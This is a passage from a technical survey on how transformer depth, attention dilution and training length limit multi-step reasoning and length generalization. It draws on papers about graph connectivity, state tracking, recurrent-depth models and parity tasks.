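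Limiting each token to a fixed number of text blocks also keeps attention sharp, but a selector then has to find the right block among more candidates as the text grows. Hu and colleagues compared two such designs, NSA and HiLS. The spread of attention hardly changed with length in either, yet HiLS retrieved a single fact 99% of the time at 512,000 tokens, while NSA did so only 25% of the time at 32,000. At 64,000 tokens, at least one layer of HiLS ranked a block with the needed fact first in 98% of cases, compared with 10% for NSA.

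More layers do not reliably sharpen attention either. Veličković and colleagues point out that a layer with evenly spread attention outputs roughly an average, which narrows the spread of scores in the next layer. In a network without residual connections whose tokens attend in both directions, one layer with fully diluted attention would dilute attention in every later layer. Residual connections prevent this by carrying each token's own state forward, so later layers can widen the spread again.

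### Handling long text by ignoring it

Some early models stayed stable on long inputs because distant text had almost no effect on them. ALiBi, a method of representing position, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Chi and colleagues trained 12-layer models on texts of 512 tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The models predicted the same tokens in every test, and only the amount of text before those tokens changed. On scientific papers, ALiBi's perplexity was 5.57 with 512 tokens of text, 5.94 with 2,048 and 5.95 with 8,192, so the most distant 6,000 or so tokens made practically no difference.

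Models with explicit sliding windows failed on long texts when they used distances on which they had never trained. With a window of 100 tokens, the latest 512 tokens accounted for more than 99% of the gradient, and perplexity stayed at about 7.0 up to 8,192 tokens. With a window of 320, the effective field was 1,536 tokens, three times the training length, and perplexity jumped from 6 to about 200. Training on longer texts could fix this. A model with a window of 160 had failed in the same way but became stable after training on texts of 1,024 tokens.

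These are small models from 2022, but the distinction still matters for interpreting test results. A model can have flat perplexity on long inputs while using only very nearby tokens, so flat perplexity doesn't show that it can reliably use distant ones.

### Attention decay in deeper models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how mean attention falls with distance in models of different depth. Attention at 20 tokens back was 76% lower than at 5 tokens back in the 12-layer GPT-2, 67% lower in the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B and 58% lower in the 24-layer OPT-1.3B. At 80 tokens back, it was 92%, 90% and 82% lower.

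The order matches the idea that depth slows the decay, but three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six. The models also come from different families, with different training data and methods of representing position. The measurements stop at 95 tokens, about the length of a paragraph, so they provide little evidence about distances of thousands of tokens.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that the rate of decay does not predict retrieval, but OPT, the model with the slowest decay, did best when the models had to recall a name 80 tokens back and rank it above three distractors. OPT succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 58.5% for Llama and 10% for GPT-2. Their intervention supports the conclusion better. Adding a bonus to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation raised attention to them by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama 1B did not improve, however, and OPT's gains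 at short distances were offset by losses at longer ones. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the bonus may have had less effect farther back.

The analysis excluded a distance of 100 tokens because attention there rose to 3.7 times its level at five tokens in Llama 1B. The token sampled at that distance was the first token of the text.

### Why larger models attend to the first token

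Language models often put most of their attention on the first token, even when it only marks the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this protects them from over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and too much blending makes the tokens' states nearly identical. A head that attends to the first token adds almost nothing because that token's value vector is very small, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports. One head in Gemma 7B, for example, responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token.

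To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". When they removed the starting marker, the change spread much further through the other tokens' states. They also counted how many attention heads in three sizes of Llama 3.1 put an average of at least 80% of their attention on the first token.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads fixed on the first token |
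|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

Larger models thus leave a greater share of their heads idle at any moment, which fits the claim that depth increases the risk of over-mixing. But width and the number of heads also grow with depth in this family, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth. The effect of training-text length is clearer. In models of about 120 million parameters, all trained on five billion tokens, idling was nearly absent with training texts of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones.

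Idle heads do not mean that the extra size is wasted, because the largest model still has about 3,500 heads that put less than 80% of their weight on the first token, compared with about 550 in the smallest. But idle heads make mean attention distance almost useless for comparing models. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a head with 80% of its weight on the first token has a mean distance of roughly 80,000 or more, even if the only content it uses comes from the previous word.

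### When the latest tokens fade first

Over-mixing can put the last tokens at risk rather than the most distant ones, according to the earlier paper *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024). Information flows only forward, so an early token can reach the final state through many intermediate tokens, but the last token can reach it only through its own position. In a three-layer network that reads 100 tokens, the first token has 5,050 paths to the final state and the last has one. In a convolutional network, by contrast, the centre has the most paths and the edges have the fewest.

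The paper proves that if information about position fades with distance, the final states of a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated converge as the sequences grow. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at some length the two states become identical and the model must give the same answer to both. In Gemma 7B, the difference approached that limit after about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed the collapse, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states distinct, which is consistent with attention being diluted most among similar tokens.

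When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first. A hint to check carefully also helped considerably, so the model could probably still recover the zero at that length.

More depth does not necessarily help, because stacking attention layers can shift influence toward the start of a text instead of spreading it evenly. Under certain assumptions about the attention weights and normalization, the final state of an infinitely deep network depends only on the first token. Real networks have mechanisms that prevent this, including residual connections and heads that favour recent text.

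### Longer training windows have a cost

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that training a model on longer texts to extend its reach can make it worse at other things. They trained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on ten billion tokens of books, using context windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. At all four model sizes, performance improved up to an intermediate window and then declined. The best window was around 2,048 tokens for language understanding and multiple-choice questions, and around 8,192 for predicting text.

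The questions in these tests came without long documents, so the tests mostly measured what the models had stored in their parameters, not how far back they could use information. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that a model has less need to memorize a fact if the training text already supplies it. In a control that kept the long sequences but removed the long-range context, both the initial gain and the later decline disappeared.

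The researchers tested this explanation more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They gave every training question eight documents and varied how many were relevant. Models trained with a larger number of relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the test had no documents or misleading ones.

The trade-off may shift at larger scales. The largest model trained from scratch had 750 million parameters, and all four sizes were trained on the same ten billion tokens, so the experiment could not show whether more data or a much larger model would make the best window longer.

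## How many dependent steps a network of fixed depth can take

With full attention, the last token of a text can draw on any other token in a single layer, but finding one fact may be only the first of many steps. A layer computes all its outputs at once from the outputs of the layer below, so no lookup can use the result of another lookup in the same layer. A network with 32 layers can therefore do 32 rounds of lookups per pass, however long its input is.

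In the parcel puzzle, ten jumbled statements lead from Anna through Ben, Carla and others to Lisbon. The puzzle is a small directed graph in which each person is a node with a link to the next. A network that follows one link per layer needs ten layers to trace Anna's parcel. On a longer chain, a 32-layer network of this kind would fail at the thirty-third link.

### Doubling the distance in every round

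The network needs far fewer rounds if it updates every statement's pointer at once, not only Anna's. At the start, each statement points one link ahead. In each round, the network replaces each statement's pointer with a copy of the pointer held by the statement it points to. After the first round, Anna's statement points to Carla, two links ahead, and all the others also point two links ahead. The second round extends the pointers to four links and the third to eight. The fourth takes Anna's pointer to the end of the chain, in Lisbon. Ten links take four rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. In general, *n* links take log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up.

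Most of these lookups have nothing to do with Anna, but they cost no extra layers because attention handles all tokens in parallel.

Doubling also works when the links branch. Each node then stores the set of nodes within a given number of links. If Lisbon is within eight links of some node, and that node is within eight links of Anna, then Lisbon is within sixteen links of Anna.

Another use is tracking something that changes. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a list gives a thousand swaps. A person would follow the swaps one at a time, but a network can finish in ten rounds. Any two successive rearrangements of the cups combine into a single one, so the network can merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement remains.

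### What the theory guarantees

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can carry out both kinds of doubling. One of their tasks is graph connectivity, which asks whether a path leads from one node to another. The other is recognizing a regular language, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can identify by reading one symbol at a time. Tracking the ball under the cups is a task of this second kind.

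Earlier work showed that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, TC⁰ excludes graph connectivity and the harder regular languages. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can solve either task for inputs of every length, however well it is trained.

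The new result is that depth proportional to log *n* is enough for both tasks. Equivalently, *d* layers can handle inputs of size up to 2^O(*d*), so adding a fixed number of layers multiplies the largest input size by a constant factor. By contrast, each extra layer in a stack of convolutions adds only a constant amount to the distance information can travel.

Merrill and Sabharwal applied the result to the depths of real models. They reported that 32 layers, as in the smaller Llama 3.1 models, are enough for strings of length 107 and graphs with 128 nodes, and that 80 layers, as in Llama 3.1 70B, are enough for strings of length 440,000 and graphs with 2.1 billion nodes.

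The published string lengths are slightly too high. The string construction needs 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A string of length 107 needs 33 layers and one of length 440,000 needs 81, in each case one more than the model has. The graph construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers, which does give the published figures.

| Layers | String length, as published | String length, from the layer count | Graph nodes |
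|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 | 64 | 128 |
| 80 | 440,000 | 262,144 | 2.1 billion |

(The formulas in the paper's corollaries are more cautious. They give about 54 and 220,000 for strings, and 64 and 1.07 billion for graphs.)

The slip matters little, because all these figures describe what particular constructions can do, not the most that any network of that depth could do. They also vary greatly between constructions. One version for strings repeats the same eight layers and needs 8⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 9 layers in total, so it handles strings of at most 4 symbols with 32 layers and 256 symbols with 80.

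A bigger problem with the graph figures is context length. The construction takes *n*² tokens to describe the graph and another *n*³ blank tokens as working space, so a graph with 128 nodes needs more than two million tokens, and one with 2.1 billion nodes needs about 10²⁸. A million-token window fits at most 99 nodes, and 32 layers are enough for that many, so an 80-layer model would run out of window long before it ran out of depth. The construction also uses attention heads that attend to later tokens, which most language models lack.

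*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) describes a transformer that writes out a depth-first search, following a path until it reaches a dead end and then backtracking. Before each move, a network with *k* layers (three or more) can check whether the target lies within 1 + 2^(*k*−3) links. Each added layer therefore roughly doubles the look-ahead distance, and ten layers can look 129 links ahead. But each token's vector needs a slot for every node, so the network has to become wider as the graph grows. The paper's proof that training can find the search algorithm covers only a two-layer version without the longer look-ahead.

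### The cost of using width or written steps instead

Widening a network does not replace depth on these tasks. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width or its number of blank tokens grows polynomially with input length.

*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proves that two attention layers can tell one large cycle from two cycles of half the size if the width is proportional to the number of nodes. This seems to contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's result. The network in the proof gathers every link into a single token, and the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately, then solves the problem. The proof allows that part to compute any function, so the sequential work happens in a component whose own depth isn't counted. Real feed-forward parts are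 shallow, so Merrill and Sabharwal's result is the better guide to real models.

Written reasoning adds sequential steps, but a transformer still cannot solve problems outside TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the input length. The obvious method writes down one link at a time, so a chain of a thousand links takes about a thousand passes through the network. If each round of computation instead doubled the number of links covered, the same chain would take about ten rounds within one pass. However, a model can keep writing for as long as a problem requires, whereas its depth is normally fixed before training.

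### Networks trained on the task

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether it does on a harder version of the cup puzzle. Each symbol stood for one of the 60 even permutations of five objects, and after every symbol the network had to output the combined permutation so far. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 symbols. For each depth and width, they took the best of several training runs and recorded the last position at which accuracy was at least 95%.

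In networks of width 512 with 6 to 24 layers, doubling the length a network could handle took about 4.8 more layers. The fitted length rises from about 23 symbols at 6 layers to about 310 at 24. The string construction needs a similar 4 layers per doubling, but it guarantees only 16 symbols at 24 layers, far fewer than the trained networks handled.

Increasing the width helped far less than adding layers. In six-layer networks, each doubling of the width added only about seven symbols, from roughly 9 at a width of 128 to 30 at a width of 1,024. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of hundreds of trillions to match the 24-layer network, though four widths are too few to support such an extrapolation.

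These conditions favour learning because the networks trained on a single task and received the correct intermediate result after every symbol. Training on internet text seldom provides either.

### A limit that may lie beyond every real input

If strings can be any length, extra layers only move the failure to longer strings, assuming the conjectures hold. For strings of up to 100,000 symbols, the construction needs 73 layers, so an 80-layer network could in principle remove the failure. It could therefore be true that fixed-depth transformers cannot track state in general, even if an 80-layer transformer can track it through any list its users will give it.

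Some chains of dependent steps don't allow this shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal note that, under another standard conjecture, even depth proportional to a power of log *n*, where *n* is the input's size, is too little for some problems. Examples include working out the output of a logic circuit and deciding whether a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C" is consistent. Following a link requires only the previous node, so two links combine into one longer link. But a rule with two conditions depends on two separate chains of reasoning, and there is no known way to merge such steps as compactly.

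### Whether language models combine steps across their layers

Large language models have enough layers to combine many steps in one pass, but *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025), the main study of the question, found no sign that they do. It examined models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen families, primarily the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Layers in the second half of the network added much smaller updates to the residual stream, relative to its size, than layers in the first half.

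Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' updates changed. The updates changed a great deal when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network, but little when it was in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half also had almost no effect on the processing of future tokens, although it did affect the prediction of the current one. They also used the logit lens, which converts the running total at each layer directly into a prediction. From about the middle of the network onward, these predictions moved steadily toward the final one. The second half thus seems mostly to adjust the probabilities of the next token.

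If a network combines steps across layers, it should use its later layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later computation. The score did not rise with the number of steps in multi-step factual questions or with the difficulty of mathematics problems. In a separate test, they erased the information at one token and one layer at a time. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers, including those needed only for later steps, mattered until about the middle of the network. A network that worked through the steps in order would have needed the later numbers for longer.

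Last, they compared models of different sizes by training linear maps to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up the small model corresponded to one halfway up the large model. They concluded that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. The match shows that the two models do things in a similar order, but a linear map with some remaining error could miss computations that only the larger model performs.

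Most of these experiments used ten or twenty examples per condition, so they could have missed a modest effect, but other studies mostly agree with them. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that the share of layers doing substantial work stays about the same as models grow. The share did not rise on harder tasks or in models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe early layers as guessing common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), the part of a model's prediction error that depends on depth is roughly inversely proportional to depth. One would expect this if most layers make small corrections to the same estimate.

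If only 40 of 80 layers combine steps, the string construction can handle 256 symbols instead of 262,144. But if that share stays constant as models get deeper, a model with twice as many layers would still have twice as many that combine steps.

A simpler test suggests that training is a more immediate obstacle than depth. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three short sentences stating people's birth years, three more each stating that two people were born in the same year, and a question. The model had to work out whose year to look up and then look it up, without writing anything in between. No model reliably beat guessing, which succeeds a third of the time. Transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did reach about 50% when there was no background text. When the question required only one lookup, every model scored at least 99.1% without background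 text. Networks this size have more than enough layers for two lookups, so a lack of layers cannot explain the failure.

### Evidence that models can learn to use their depth

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that earlier studies had missed an effect of difficulty on how models use their layers by averaging over many answer tokens and defining difficulty loosely. They tested models on short family stories that required combining 2 to 10 relationships to complete a sentence with one word, such as "grandson". In most small models, answers to easy and hard stories began to emerge at the same layer. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, answers to easier stories emerged several layers earlier. Models also generally spent more layers moving information between tokens when they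 had to combine more relationships.

The pattern became clearer when Curth and colleagues retrained all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories from the task. Answers to longer stories then emerged in later layers, especially in the larger models. However, the fully retrained models lost their general ability to produce language. Models with only their attention parameters retrained kept that ability and still solved the stories, but their answers emerged at about the same layer regardless of difficulty. General language modelling may therefore compete with multi-step reasoning for the same layers.

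Csordás and colleagues also found that small models that they trained from scratch on mathematics made more use of their depth. The effect was stronger in a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. On puzzles about who is lying, *SanSi* (2026), another model of this type, could handle 3 steps with one repetition, 6 with two and 11 with four. The evidence against step-by-step use of depth thus applies mainly to models trained on general text, not to transformers as such.

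Deeper models usually have more parameters too, so their better results could come from either. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by making deeper networks narrower. At equal parameter counts, deeper networks were better at combining familiar words in new ways. But on three of the four tasks, most of the gain came from the first two to six layers, and even the deepest networks consistently failed on new sentence structures.

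The largest gains from depth come from a different kind of network. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals by trial and error, without demonstrations or rewards. Earlier such systems typically had two to five layers. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance 2 to 5 times on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times in some long mazes and more than 50 times on some humanoid tasks. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. In one task, a humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself toward the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there. In a walled maze, results kept improving up to 1,024 layers.

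The mazes give the best evidence that the additional layers helped with long-range structure. In one maze, the robot must first move away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer network rated positions roughly by their straight-line distance to the goal, so it gave high ratings to places on the wrong side of the wall. The 64-layer network's ratings followed the open route. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained the networks only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested them on longer trips. The 4-layer network reached only the nearest goal, 4 units away. The 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest goal, which required combining shorter trips it had learned into a route across a maze spanning 6 units.

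Part of the gain came from better data, because deeper networks explored more of the maze. To isolate the rest, the researchers trained a deep and a shallow network on the same recorded experience. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the data came from a deep network, but both did poorly when it came from a shallow one. Depth also helped little or not at all with several other learning algorithms, or when training used a fixed set of recordings.

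These networks have no attention layers and choose a new action at every moment, so they do much of their sequential work over time rather than within a single pass. The experiments show that extra layers can greatly improve a network's estimate of how to reach a distant goal, but not that each layer carries out another step of a plan or that language models would gain as much.

### Why scale helps on some graphs and not others

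Small transformers can learn the doubling method described above. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer networks to choose the next node on the way to a goal. They traced the computation inside a trained network and found that it stored a set of reachable nodes for each node and merged these sets in successive layers. Learning this method required carefully chosen training graphs, because randomly generated graphs rarely required a long search. A network trained on random graphs did poorly even on searches of five steps. Larger graphs were also harder to learn, and adding parameters did not help.

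Roy and Saparov (2025) found in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* that how much scale helps depends on the shape of the graph. They trained each network on a single graph, using examples that named two nodes and stated whether a path led from the first to the second, then tested it on unseen pairs. On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, wider networks were more accurate, approaching 100%. On ten separate chains of ten nodes each, widening the network did not improve accuracy on unseen pairs, and it increased the test loss, a measure of error that also reflects confidence.

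The grid allows a shortcut because its links run only upward or to the right, so a path exists exactly when the goal is neither lower nor farther left than the start. A network that learns each node's coordinates can compare them in one step, however far apart the nodes are. Separate chains have no such coordinates, because the network must also determine whether two nodes belong to the same chain. Larger networks succeeded on grids by finding a way to avoid a long chain of steps, so their success doesn't show that they could carry one out.

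The shape of the graph may be only part of the explanation. A ten-by-ten grid has 2,925 connected pairs, but ten chains of ten nodes have only 450, so the training data had far fewer positive examples for chains. When Roy and Saparov lengthened the ten chains to a total of 200 nodes or more, accuracy rose to nearly 100% without a larger network. They varied only the network's width and always used four layers, so a deeper network might have done better on the short chains.

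## Whether models trained on short problems solve longer ones

A network with enough layers to solve a long problem may still fail at it because of what it learned from shorter ones. Length generalization is the ability to solve problems longer than any in the training data. It matters because long examples are scarce and take more computation to train on. Models often lack it because several rules give the same answers at the trained lengths, and a model can learn one that fails on longer problems.

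### Two rules that fit the same examples

A string of zeros and ones has odd parity if it contains an odd number of ones, so 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 is odd. The general rule is to start at "even" and switch each time a one appears. Another rule is to count the ones and look up the total in a table, where 10 is even, 11 is odd, and so on up to 20. If every training string has between 10 and 20 ones, both rules fit the data. On a string with 21 ones, the general rule still gives the right answer, but the table has no entry. More training strings from the same range would not help, because both rules would fit those too.

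In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment on LaMDA, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it (continued its training on one task) with strings of 30 digits that contained 10 to 20 ones. It scored 100% within that range and no better than guessing outside it. It tended to give one answer when ones far outnumbered zeros and the other when zeros far outnumbered ones, so its accuracy swung between nearly 100% and 0% as the number of ones rose. The researchers concluded that it had learned to count the ones and compare the total with thresholds.

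Larger models did no better on problems longer than those they were trained on. Four versions of LaMDA, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, were trained on strings of 10 to 21 digits and tested on strings of up to 40. All four failed on the longer strings in much the same way. The models were also trained on small programs of length 3 to 8, in which each line computes a variable from earlier ones. They were nearly perfect at those lengths, but their accuracy dropped quickly on longer programs.

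Success on the programs depended less on the number of lines than on the longest chain of dependent steps. A model could handle programs with more operations than it had seen in training if this chain was no longer than those in the training programs. Ordinary test scores also did little to predict failure on longer inputs. Networks with the same architecture, the same data and nearly the same error at the trained lengths performed very differently on longer strings, depending on settings such as the learning rate.

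Writing out the steps helped when models learned to do it from examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues gave a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model a few short worked examples about coin flips, a version of the parity task, without further training. The model then wrote out the steps for sequences of up to 20 flips, with accuracy well above guessing. This ability did improve with model size. Fine-tuning models to write out the steps worked much less well. On strings longer than those in training, the fine-tuned models made mistakes even in their first few steps, which suggests that they were attending to the wrong digits.

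How well a model adds numbers longer than those it was trained on can depend heavily on the training length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers, however, could add 60-digit ones. Beyond a certain amount, more training examples made little difference.

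### How long the training problems must be

Theorists have tried to calculate how long training inputs must be for a network to handle longer ones correctly. They look for a length *N* such that any two networks that agree on every input up to *N* also agree on all longer inputs. A network that fits every input up to *N* would then have learned the right rule.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first such figures for transformers. Its proof uses short texts to simulate long ones. Suppose a one-layer network's answer depends only on the proportions of different letters in the text. It then gives the same answer for 10,000 letters that are 70% *a* and 30% *b* as for 10 letters in the same proportions. If two such networks give the same answers on all the short texts, they must also give the same answers on the long texts that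 the short ones simulate.

For one-layer transformers that round their numbers, a sufficient length is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

2^(*p*/γ) and *L*²Δ⁷*s*⁶τ²/ε²

Here *p* is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between a top attention score and a lower one, and *L* measures the size of the weights. Position markers repeat every Δ places, *s* is the number of different tokens, τ is how far back the network treats recent positions specially, and ε is the tolerated error. Doubling *s* multiplies the second term by 64. These are upper limits, so actual tasks may need much less. Izzo and colleagues also proved a bound for certain two-layer transformers that again grows with the size of the weights.

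Yang and colleagues studied a broader class of transformers, those that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. These transformers can express exactly the same rules as C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. For the rule "more *a*'s than *b*'s", a one-layer program needs training strings only up to a length that grows with the square of its largest constant. But no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a program with two or more layers.

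The proof uses equations that must be solved in whole numbers. For any such equation, one can write a two-layer program that accepts only strings that encode a solution. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string, just like a program that always answers "no". Anyone who could calculate a sufficient training length could therefore determine whether the equation has a solution by checking all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for every equation.

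This describes the worst case in a class of rules. Any two different rules disagree on some string of finite length. For programs of any given size, some training length is therefore enough to tell the rules apart, but there is no general way to find that length.

The length becomes calculable if the transformer also rounds inside attention, which is closer to how real hardware works. The length can then grow exponentially with the size of the network. For example, a one-layer transformer with *p* bits of precision can represent the rule "at least 2^*p* *a*'s". For *p* = 20, the threshold is about a million *a*'s, and every training string shorter than that would have the answer "no".

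*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) adds the number of training examples to the calculation. The transformers it studies also round everywhere, and they can never return to a state they have left. For example, one might move from "has seen an *a*" to "has seen an *a* and then a *b*". Parity requires switching back and forth indefinitely, so the guarantees do not cover it. Such a transformer could not represent parity for strings of unlimited length, although a large enough table would be sufficient for strings of 40 digits.

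Let *C* be an upper limit on how many of these one-way changes can occur before any difference between the learned rule and the true rule must have appeared. The theory gives no guarantee for training lengths below *C*, however many examples are used. Just above *C*, very few examples may be informative. With two letters and *C* = 20, only about one in a million random 20-letter strings would pass through all the changes in the worst case, while more than half of random 40-letter strings would. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of examples in the bound by a factor of more than 500,000.

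Experiments supported the general pattern. In one task, a network had to report whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared in texts five times longer than the ones it was trained on. For the same total number of tokens, training on fewer but longer texts often gave better results. Harder rules needed longer training texts and more of them, but the size of the trained network had relatively little effect. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic figures for real models.

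None of these bounds gets shorter for a larger network, since a larger network can represent more rules that fit the same short examples. Scale may still help, because a guarantee has to cover every rule that fits the data, or at least the typical one, while training may favour the one that also works on longer problems.

### Deeper networks on nested logic and chained facts

Additional layers made almost no difference in the clearest test of whether they help. He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, trained GPT-2 models to evaluate expressions with at most five operations, such as "1 OR (0 AND (NOT 1))". The tests varied the number of operations and the levels of nesting separately. For example, "(1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1)" has three operations but only two levels. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

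| Levels of nesting | 5 operations | 6 operations | 8 operations | 10 operations | 12 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 66% | 80% | 74% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| 6 | – | 64% | 53% | 54% | 53% |
| 7 | – | – | 53% | 51% | 53% |

Accuracy fell as soon as expressions exceeded the five operations used in training, but then showed no steady trend with length. It fell much more consistently as nesting increased, with an average correlation of −0.92, compared with −0.21 for the number of operations.

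Accuracy declined almost identically in the four-layer and eight-layer models, never differing by more than 1% at any level of nesting up to ten, twice the trained maximum. By the definitions used here, the additional layers neither removed the failure nor moved it to deeper nesting. He attributes the failure to the fixed number of layers, assuming that each layer can resolve one level. But if the number of layers were the binding limit, the eight-layer model should have stayed accurate at deeper levels than the four-layer model. More likely, both models learned similar rules that held only for shallow expressions.

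Adding layers can extend what a network learns during training. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained transformers on 2,000 invented facts that linked 200 entities through 10 relations. Each question named a starting entity and a series of relations, and the model had to give the final entity without writing out the intermediate steps. A question like "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two steps. Training moved to longer chains only after the model reached 95% accuracy on unseen questions at the current length.

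An ordinary four-layer transformer mastered chains of two or three steps. Networks with 8, 16 and 24 layers often mastered longer chains, but they failed on chains longer than those they were trained on.

Recurrent-depth models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, did extrapolate. Kohli and colleagues trained a block of four layers on chains of up to 12 steps. A model trained with eight repetitions of the block, and given more at test time, handled chains of up to 19 steps, while a model trained with six reached only 14. A model trained with a random number of repetitions, up to eight, also reached 19.

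Sharing layers probably helps because it makes every fact available at every step. In an ordinary transformer, early layers might retrieve the performer of *Imagine* and later layers the performer's spouse. If only the early layers store who the spouse is, the later layers cannot use that fact. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept 5% of facts out of all two-step training questions. Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers never learned to combine those facts, but a four-layer block repeated two or more times did.

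A recurrent-depth model needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of four facts, but then reached chains of 19 with comparatively little further training. This looks more like learning a general procedure than memorizing answers for each length.

Beyond about 15 repetitions, however, the same model gained nothing more on longer chains, and the margin by which it favored the right answer generally peaked and then shrank as repetitions continued. Bansal, Emam and colleagues had earlier named this problem overthinking. Kohli and colleagues also tried larger models, with blocks of six and eight layers, and up to 16 repetitions in training. Neither change consistently raised the ratio of the longest chain a model could solve at 60% accuracy to the longest it had mastered in training. Success also depended on the initial weights, and with a standard choice some runs did not extrapolate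 at all.

In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 facts had appeared to generalize much further, doing well on chains of 80. The researchers tested this by replacing internal states from one 60-step question with states from another, and found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. Those relations nearly determined the final entity, so the model could ignore the rest of the chain. The researchers then rebuilt the facts so that no relation led from two different entities to the same one, which removed the shortcut. Success on a very long input is therefore weak evidence of long-range reasoning unless the test rules out such shortcuts.

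### A larger network that stayed accurate at 80 times the training length

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (Wei, 2026) provides the best counterexample to the claim that scale only moves these failures. Four transformers were trained on sequences of at most 12 tokens to decide whether arithmetic expressions were well formed. All four scored 100% at the trained lengths. The three smaller ones, with about 9,000, 23,000 and 58,000 parameters, fell to nearly chance by length 50, but the largest, with about 166,000 parameters, stayed perfect up to length 1,000.

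The two largest networks both had two layers, so greater width made the difference between them. For a required accuracy of 98%, the failure seems to have gone away at every tested length up to 1,000. (The tests used 200 sequences at each length, too few to establish 99%.)

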